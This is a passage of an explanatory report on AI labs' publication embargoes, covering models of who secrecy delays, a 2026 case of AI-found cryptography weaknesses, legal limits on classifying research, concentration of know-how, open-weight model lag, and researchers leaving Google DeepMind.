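### A model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models two of these factors mathematically: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and how quickly defenders can use it. In the model, a lab has already trained an AI system useful for both attack and defence, and must decide how to release it.

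Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, can steal the system, copy it or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations and often have little money. If the lab withholds the system, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time, under the same exponential assumption as the earlier estimate of a lab's lead. For a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, releasing the system today raises expected capability after t years by

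q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the system is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

With Commey's illustrative rates, adversaries need an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute for a withheld system, and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, there would be a 61% chance that an adversary has a substitute and a 50% chance that a defender does. If the system is equally useful to both, withholding it has held back defenders more than adversaries.

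A lab shouldn't necessarily release a system just because adversaries would soon have found a substitute. If the system is five times as useful for attack as for defence, releasing it can still help adversaries more than defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. The lab also can't recall a system that people have downloaded.

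Commey combined these effects into a single measure of social welfare and compared four policies, first with one baseline set of inputs and then with 2,048 others.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders get it first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
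| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Permanent control was the best policy in 38.2% of input combinations in the highest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in only 2.5% in the lowest quarter. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not odds. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range of inputs and in 32.3% when the range was wider. The model is better for seeing which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

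#### From models to papers

Commey's result about giving defenders a head start applies quite directly to embargoes. A head start works only if defenders finish their protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

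μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's baseline, selected defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95. A six-month head start then succeeds about 60% of the time, and an unlimited one about 72%. Under an ordinary publication embargo, μ is zero for defenders outside the lab, so their probability of success is also zero, however long the embargo lasts. The lab may be protecting its own products in the meantime, but that doesn't help people who use a rival's products.

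Other parts of Commey's model apply less well to papers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded AI system, while a reader has to understand a paper, write the code and often pay for a great deal of computing. Most papers are therefore less useful than a finished AI system to unskilled attackers, and severe misuse by such attackers is the factor that most favours permanent control in Commey's results. Papers also can't be built to refuse harmful requests. Their authors can leave out working code or an important detail, which would probably stop a casual reader but not an expert. The model also leaves out rival labs, which are neither attackers nor defenders but are the main concern of people who worry about racing.

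### Would silence slow the race?

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. In a forum post after the release of GPT-4, he praised DeepMind's reticence. He thought the lab was deliberately avoiding hype and suspected that it was also keeping some of its research private. Soares expects the race towards more general AI to end in human extinction. He advised people not to do research on AI capabilities at all, but said that those who insisted should choose a lab that could keep its results private.

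Soares regretted that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. It showed that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. This is a good example for his side because any lab could apply the finding to its next model without buying more chips.

If every research group embargoed its papers, AI research would slow down. That would hurt outside researchers, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome it. An embargo at a single lab slows research much less, and if that lab is already ahead, it may only widen its lead.

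Rivals may also find the idea themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount many universities could afford. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and finding out which ones work at scale is expensive. A lab that wants to slow its rivals would probably achieve more by keeping quiet about its large experiments than about the ideas.

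Outsiders also cannot check whether a lab is withholding research. Soares was guessing that DeepMind had withheld papers, and he allowed that its results might have been harder to hype. A lab that is withholding a breakthrough looks much like one that has nothing to report. Competitors who fear a hidden breakthrough may work faster, which would defeat the purpose of withholding it. Outsiders also cannot look for dangers in a training method they have never seen, even if the lab already uses it in a product with millions of customers.

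It is also hard to publish safety research while withholding the rest. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They intended the method partly as safety work, because it let people convey goals that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off the commercial race that Soares deplores. If the labs had kept the method secret, safety researchers elsewhere would have lacked one of their main tools.

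It also matters who decides what to withhold. Commey points out that controlled access brings a lab subscriptions and user data whether or not it protects anybody, so the lab's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society. The bias can also favour too much openness, since a company might give a model away to undercut a competitor even if other people are harmed by its misuse. A lab's claim that a paper is dangerous is more credible if the lab has warned people who can do something about the danger, or has stopped using the method itself.

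### The cryptography case of late 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. Over the summer and autumn of 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to raise doubts about whether some of those problems would remain that hard. At the end of November, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

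Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Free Press Journal's summary, and OpenAI reportedly restricted its internal work on the subject to people who needed to know. OpenAI did not end that work, and it has not confirmed the report. The reported instruction goes further than an embargo, because most of OpenAI's researchers would no longer look for such results.

Anthropic published some of its own findings on lattice cryptography on 30 November, after sharing the work privately with several cryptographers. Lattice cryptography is the basis of several "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the proposed attack would need more computing than known attacks, so it broke no standard in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption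 Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the panel and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She also notes the irony that the panel's appearance fed rumours of a disaster before the panel had said anything.

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish were more serious. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, called discoveries by American companies "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a separate statement, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

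#### The reported request for a pause

A day later, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

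In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likewise reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every lab had complied. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI.

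#### What the two labs disclosed

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards, but they did not name any vulnerable algorithm.

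This is a strong case for temporary secrecy by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. The post-quantum standards already provide a remedy because they rest on different mathematics, and people can install them without knowing how the attack works. The labs also have less commercial reason to stay silent about a broken code than about a training method. They told the government, which could warn everyone else.

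Six months of secrecy would probably be too short, however. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details and are hurrying, don't expect to finish switching their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer. New encryption also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, so the details could still do harm after everyone has switched.

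However, two labs found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google had also made some progress. Others may well find them too, particularly now that they know the weaknesses exist. The labs' silence allows more time for the switch, but nobody knows how much.

#### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that labs should disclose such findings carefully and allow time for repairs, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people can trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded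 a company that sells encryption products.

Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her argument with approval, yet in the same statement promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards could also hinder an academic who wants to test a code before criminals do.

The disagreement depends partly on whether a hostile government would discover an attack independently or steal it from a lab. A lab that stops looking for attacks leaves less to steal, but it loses the chance to warn people before the government finds one on its own. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which favours Goldwasser, although both had some of the world's most capable models, which most other groups lack. Better security at the labs would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

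### Secrecy ordered by governments

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and others began voluntarily withholding papers in 1940 for fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. One of those papers showed that graphite was excellent for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. They might have noticed their mistake if they had read the American paper.

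The physicists' silence could not hide the basic science of nuclear fission, which was already public. Szilard's earlier attempt to keep fission research unpublished had failed in 1939 because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped writing about fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Competitors today could draw a similar conclusion from a sudden gap in a lab's publications.

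In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, until the government decides otherwise. Mark and Scher see the act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and point out that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group or other non-state body possessing a nuclear weapon. Secrecy can't fully explain that, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. A researcher can develop many AI methods with only a few chips.

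#### The constitutional limits

Classifying AI research in the United States would require a new law from Congress, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a serious obstacle to it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To block a paper, the government would have to show that it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

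A working method for breaking bank encryption might meet that test. A paper like Chinchilla almost certainly would not, because its danger depends on what others might build with it years later. American law is therefore much more likely to allow secrecy meant to prevent misuse than secrecy meant to prevent racing.

Even nuclear secrets have been hard to protect in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

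Cryptographers have fought over the same question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence before he could publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1996 a district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it remains unsettled how far the First Amendment covers software.

#### Review before publication

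Having officials review papers before publication is a milder measure than classification. Scher lists such reviews among 28 ways to check whether countries are complying with a proposed treaty against superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban some research and allow related work to continue under supervision, and inspectors might examine both research plans and finished papers. Scher works at MIRI, Soares's organisation. The proposal takes the racing argument much further than any embargo does, because it would stop labs from doing the most advanced research.

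The United States has tried voluntary review of cryptography research. In 1981 a study group that included university representatives recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, which avoided most of the constitutional problems but made the scheme depend on their cooperation.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not a private company's rules for its own staff, and it usually allows officials to ask a lab to keep quiet as long as they don't threaten it. The NSA's reported request would therefore not have needed a new law or a judge's approval. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A magazine can appeal against a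 court order in public, but if a lab quietly agrees to a request, outside researchers may never learn that the request was made.

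## Do embargoes concentrate AI know-how in a few firms?

Embargoes probably concentrate know-how somewhat, but they are not the main reason a few firms lead in AI. Most of the best models' performance comes from enormous amounts of computing power, which a paper can't provide. Methods matter more for small models, so an embargo probably hurts developers with few chips more than it hurts large rivals. This could change if AI takes over much of the research and labs keep their best models to themselves.

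### Know-how and a leading lab's other advantages

A lab may be ahead because it has better training methods, more chips, better data or more customers. An embargo directly protects only the methods. If Google published all its training methods, it would still own its data centres and search engine.

A short lead in methods can become a lasting lead in chips and data. A lab that has a better method to itself for a few months may win customers, and it can use their payments to buy chips. The customers also supply data, because many technology products record how people use them, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out. The lab keeps the chips and the data after the paper comes out.

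Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, and universities built one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. However, secrecy can't explain most of industry's dominance, because industry's share had been growing for a decade, including the years when companies published freely. The cost of training is a more likely explanation.

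### What a firm's own methods are worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of a firm's methods from that of its computing power. The three MIT researchers studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with the computing power that went into training it, using this equation:

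log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + shared progress + the firm's own methods + everything else

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. Shared progress means improvements that appeared across the whole field. The firm's own methods are whatever made one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same computing power in the same period, including good data and engineering as well as secret techniques.

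Computing power explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models. Firms' own methods explained 14 to 18%, and as much as 34% when the researchers split the models of ten major developers into large and small ones. Shared progress explained 3 to 10%. Most of the remaining variation was between individual models, even those from the same company.

The results differ greatly between the best models and small, efficient ones. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model at the start of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared an early small model with a later one, each of which scored a little over 15%.

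| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model (score rose from 30% to 85%) | Smallest model to pass 15% (score rose from 17% to 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Firm's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, growth in computing power was enough to explain the entire gain. The later small model needed only a fiftieth of the earlier one's computing power, and firms' own methods contributed about as much to that saving as shared progress did. A developer with few chips therefore has more to gain than a frontier lab from learning another firm's methods.

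OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4.5, so the figure for the best models depends on an outside estimate. That estimate is about eight times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a very large model released later. An overestimate would make computing power look too important and GPT-4.5 look inefficient for its size, which is the pattern in the table. But even if the true amount were a tenth of the estimate, computing power would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, and computing power remained the largest factor at the frontier.

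Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its computing power as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclose little about their methods, were too uncertain to show that they had an efficiency advantage.

The study also can't isolate the effect of embargoes. It gives each firm one fixed advantage for the whole two and a half years, so a method that a firm had to itself for only six months would mostly count as variation between models. It excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which owed much of its success to a new training method.

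Shared progress made computing power 7.5 times as effective over the period, but nearly all of that gain came before mid-2024. The estimate for the following nine months is slightly lower. Labs had begun to publish less by then, which may have slowed the spread of ideas. They were also shifting effort to the reasoning models that the study excludes, so the numbers can't show which explanation is right.

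### Why labs may all end up withholding

Suppose two labs each have one new idea. A lab gets 2 points from using its own idea and 3 points from reading the other lab's paper. Publishing costs it 2 points, because it gives up its head start. With these invented numbers, the results are:

| | Lab B publishes | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A publishes** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
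| **Lab A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A gets 2 points more by withholding its paper. Lab B is in the same position, so both withhold and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 each if both had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Universities and start-ups lose too, since they can no longer read either paper, but their losses don't affect the labs' decision.

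When both labs withhold, they are worse off only if each would have gained more from the other's paper than it would have lost by publishing its own. If each lost 4 points by giving up its head start, both would do better by withholding, getting 2 points each instead of the 1 they would get if both published.

Publishing also helps a lab recruit. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), thought this mattered most for talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. If easier recruitment were worth 3 points to a lab, publishing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Google in 2017 and DeepSeek in 2025 may have been in this position. An embargo lets a lab keep some of the recruiting benefit while giving up less of its head start, which may be why DeepMind delayed many papers instead of refusing them all.

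In many dilemmas of this kind, people can keep cooperation going by refusing to help anyone who stopped helping them. AI labs can't easily do this with papers, because withholding a paper from one secretive rival means withholding it from everyone.

### Are companies disclosing less?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data and the amount of computing power they used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

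Part of the fall in scores comes from stricter criteria. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and assessed some secretive companies for the first time. But six companies that had taken part in 2024 also lost points, including OpenAI (down 14), Meta (down 29) and the French company Mistral (down 37). Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

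The index is only a rough guide to know-how, because it also covers matters such as privacy policies and energy use. An embargoed paper might not affect the score. Google lost just 6 points in the year DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules.

### What openness does to competition

Bostrom argued that openness narrows the gaps between developers racing to build advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them can build models near the frontier. A single company is then less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI.

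A close race also makes it harder for the leader to slow down. Bostrom imagined a lab that needs six more months to make a nearly finished system safe. If competitors are right behind, it may have to choose between the safety work and its lead. This supports some secrecy, but only weakly supports embargoes as they exist, because a six-month embargo on one paper adds less than six months of lead and the lab doesn't have to spend that time on safety.

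Secrecy also favours large research groups, since each group has to make every discovery for itself. Suppose a new kind of model requires three discoveries. In a year, a large lab has an 80% chance of making each one and a small lab has a 40% chance. If neither can read anyone else's work, the large lab has a 51% chance of making all three and the small lab has a 6% chance, a ratio of eight to one. If other researchers have already published two of the discoveries, the chances rise to 80% and 40%, a ratio of two to one.

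#### Do published methods mostly help the rich?

Once everyone has the same methods, the firms with the most chips can do the most with them. Bostrom expected openness to make influence over AI match existing wealth and power more closely, partly because money can buy computing power. He noted that some people might prefer this to control by whichever lab happened to make a breakthrough. He also described computing power as fairly widely distributed, including between countries. That is harder to say now that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI.

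The equation from Mertens and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much difference publication makes. Suppose a lab has 100 times as much computing power as a university and discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient. If the university's model scores 30% without the method, the lab's model would score about 75% with it. Publishing the method would raise the university's score to about 38% and leave the lab's unchanged, so the gap would shrink from about 45 percentage points to 37.

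In this example, publication helps the university but leaves most of the gap. The real benefit could be smaller, because some methods work only in very large training runs and others take a skilled team to apply. It could also be larger for a method aimed at small models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, because its training data was carefully selected.

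A rich firm may even gain from publishing an idea that makes something else it owns more valuable. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Rivals can copy the technique, but the company still profits from its own deposits. Similarly, a firm that rents out computing power may benefit when others learn to build more useful models, though it has much less reason to help a competitor improve a chatbot.

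### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

By most estimates, developers of open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading labs, which suggests that those labs don't have a large advantage in know-how.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with a model that Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

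Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its previous analysis. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed one was not clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the lag to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

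The gap is wider in some areas. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The British government's AI institute had found a gap of four to seven months in that field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap also varies with the type of test. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

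On many public tests, an open-weight model matches a closed one within about six months. If a lab launched a model and embargoed the paper on it for six months, an open model might well have matched it on those tests before the paper came out. The open model's developers would not necessarily know how the lab had achieved its results, because they might have trained on the closed model's answers or reached the same score by another method.

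These estimates also start from the day a closed model went on sale. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it, and labs may never release some models. Open-weight developers also take time to release finished models, so the real lag is longer than estimated only if closed labs take longer.

### Chinese labs as a counterweight

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some of those companies also publish their methods. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. As long as Chinese labs keep publishing, an American or British lab can't keep an idea to itself once a Chinese lab also finds it. American labs can read the Chinese papers without publishing anything in return, like the lab that gets 5 points in the payoff table.

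Releasing a model shares much less know-how than people sometimes assume. A developer who downloads one can adapt it, examine it or use it to train another model, but usually can't repeat the process that produced it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with full details of the training data. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta an average of 30 points for transparency, below the average for all 13 companies. Some less famous projects are far more open. A public Swiss consortium, for instance, released its model with the data and training code.

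Chinese labs may also publish less as they catch up, because they will have more to lose. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through Alibaba's own online service. Meta likewise let outsiders download its Llama models, but not Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026. Companies also become more open, as Amazon did when it released Ergo in December 2026.

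### What if AI does the research?

So far, a lab's know-how has mostly been in the heads of its staff and in its documents and code. If an AI model can do much of the research, the model becomes part of that know-how, and the lab can keep it to itself by not selling access.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers what labs would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They asked in August and September 2025, and most of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier labs or universities. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models for internal use and four expected labs to release them to the public. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or expected something in between.

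In 12 interviews, researchers argued that selling such a model would help competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that costs $1 million in salaries. With savings like that, a lab could earn more by using the model itself than by renting it out.

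Financial pressure could also lead labs to release models. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want growing revenue. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said. Interviewees mentioned financial pressure in ten interviews and possible government intervention in seven.

The sample is small and probably unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had already written about self-improving AI. The interviews also predate the models of 2026. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have sold very capable models, but OpenAI has also used an unreleased one to produce its 722 mathematics manuscripts. One interviewee had expected labs to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' answers.

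Keeping a model that can do AI research inside the lab would concentrate know-how much more than a publication embargo does, because rivals would miss all the ideas the model might produce rather than one paper's idea for a while. Know-how would also become harder to separate from computing power, since a firm with more chips could run more automated researchers.

But if several labs have such models, each may rediscover the others' ideas sooner. By the earlier formula, if the average time to rediscovery fell from 12 months to three, a six-month embargo would give a lead of 2.6 months instead of 4.7. Embargoes would then matter less among the leading labs, but everyone without a comparable model would fall further behind.

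## Why do researchers leave, and what holds them back?

Tighter publication rules have probably led some researchers to leave Google DeepMind, but higher pay, shares in younger companies and the lab's shift toward products seem to have mattered more. What holds researchers back depends mostly on where they work. In London a contract can keep them from joining a rival for up to a year, but in California such a contract is void, so they can usually start at a competitor as soon as they resign.

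### What the right to publish is worth

In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern asked postdoctoral biologists about all the job offers they had received. Employers that let their scientists publish offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower than those that did not.

Stern found that job offers allowing scientists to publish came with lower salaries, but only when he compared offers made to the same person. The most sought-after scientists tended to get both a high salary and permission to publish, so comparing different people hid the trade-off.

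Later work suggests that scientists vary widely around the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden. A company that forbids publishing could therefore hire people who don't mind, without paying much extra. But the most able scientists tended to care more, and Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms that forbid publishing would struggle to recruit them.

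An embargo restricts researchers less than a ban does, so a lab should need to offer less extra pay to make up for it. How much less depends on why a researcher wants to publish. Someone who needs papers to get a better job loses little if one appears six months late, unless they are about to apply. The risk is greater for a researcher who wants credit for being first. If rivals need a year on average to find the same idea, the earlier formula gives a 39% chance that one finds it during a six-month embargo.

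Both studies concern biologists on ordinary salaries. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but those who do are unlikely to refuse because of the new lab's publication rules, and their current lab couldn't keep them just by relaxing its own.

### DeepMind's losses

Zeki Data, a firm of hiring analysts, produced the most detailed count of who moves between labs, and Nolan reported its findings in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The count included research scientists and machine-learning engineers but left out managers, executives and interns, and it may have missed people who share little about their jobs online.

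In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest regional drop Zeki found at any major lab.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in these staff | Share of DeepMind's leavers, past 12 months |
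|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12 (second quarter of 2023), 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

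#### What the ratio can and can't show

A lab's ratio of hires to departures can fall even if departures don't rise. If 100 people leave every year and the lab cuts its hiring from 1,200 to 200, the ratio drops from 12 to 2. The fall in DeepMind's ratio may partly reflect slower hiring.

The starting point may also be unusual, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023. Zeki may have counted the Brain staff as new arrivals, which would have raised the ratio for that quarter. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, so the latest ratio covers only part of a quarter.

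The dates don't fit the six-month embargo especially well either. The comparison starts about two years before the Financial Times reported the rules in April 2025, and the two ratios alone can't show how much of the fall came before then. Carlini says publishing had become harder at DeepMind over several years, so the restrictions could have affected departures before anyone reported them. But Google also reorganised its AI research and launched Gemini in those years, which could have affected departures too.

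#### Why Anthropic doesn't have the same problem

Anthropic generally withholds work on making models more capable, yet it had the highest of the ratios Zeki reported and attracted more of the researchers who left DeepMind than any other company. This suggests that being unable to publish isn't the main reason researchers leave.

Anthropic's ratio of arrivals to departures partly reflects its growth. A lab grows by its arrivals minus its departures, so the share of staff who leave in a year is roughly the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. That gives about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because they combine average growth over several years with ratios for 2025 alone, but Anthropic still seems unusually good at keeping its researchers.

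Researchers can learn Anthropic's publishing policy before they join, and those who dislike it can go elsewhere. Many at DeepMind joined when the lab published freely, and the rules changed later. Anthropic's success therefore shows that many good researchers will accept limits on publishing when they join, but not that they will accept new limits in a job they already have. Anthropic also publishes safety and security research, which was enough for Carlini when he left DeepMind over publishing.

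A better test would compare DeepMind researchers whose papers the embargo covers with colleagues whose papers it doesn't. Zeki's breakdown by subject comes closest. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which combine text with images or sound, made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind did better in robotics and in machine learning for science, which the embargo probably affects less.

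The embargo may be driving people out, but higher pay elsewhere could explain that pattern equally well, because rival labs will pay most for people who can build language models. Nolan describes the difference as a net loss in these specialities. But if two people joined DeepMind for each one who left over the whole year, it would have gained about 31 language-model specialists for every 19 it lost.

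The embargo is a poor explanation for departures from the AlphaFold team, because it probably never covered the team's work. The AlphaFold2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work, including projects related to Gemini.

#### Other reasons to leave

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The reasons Nolan listed from them did not include publication rules. One former engineer complained that researchers who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

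A lab's shift to products and its publication rules are hard to separate as reasons for leaving. A lab that sells its research has more reason to keep it secret, so a researcher may dislike both changes and resign without deciding which was worse. Neither higher pay nor a looser embargo would bring back the kind of work researchers did before the shift.

Investors also made it easier for well-known researchers to leave and start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press comment, cites a New York Times reporter who attributes Jeff Dean's departure to venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Google's parent company invested in Dean's new firm, so he and Google seem to have parted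 on good terms.

Some people left on principle. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting from the inside against Google's deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

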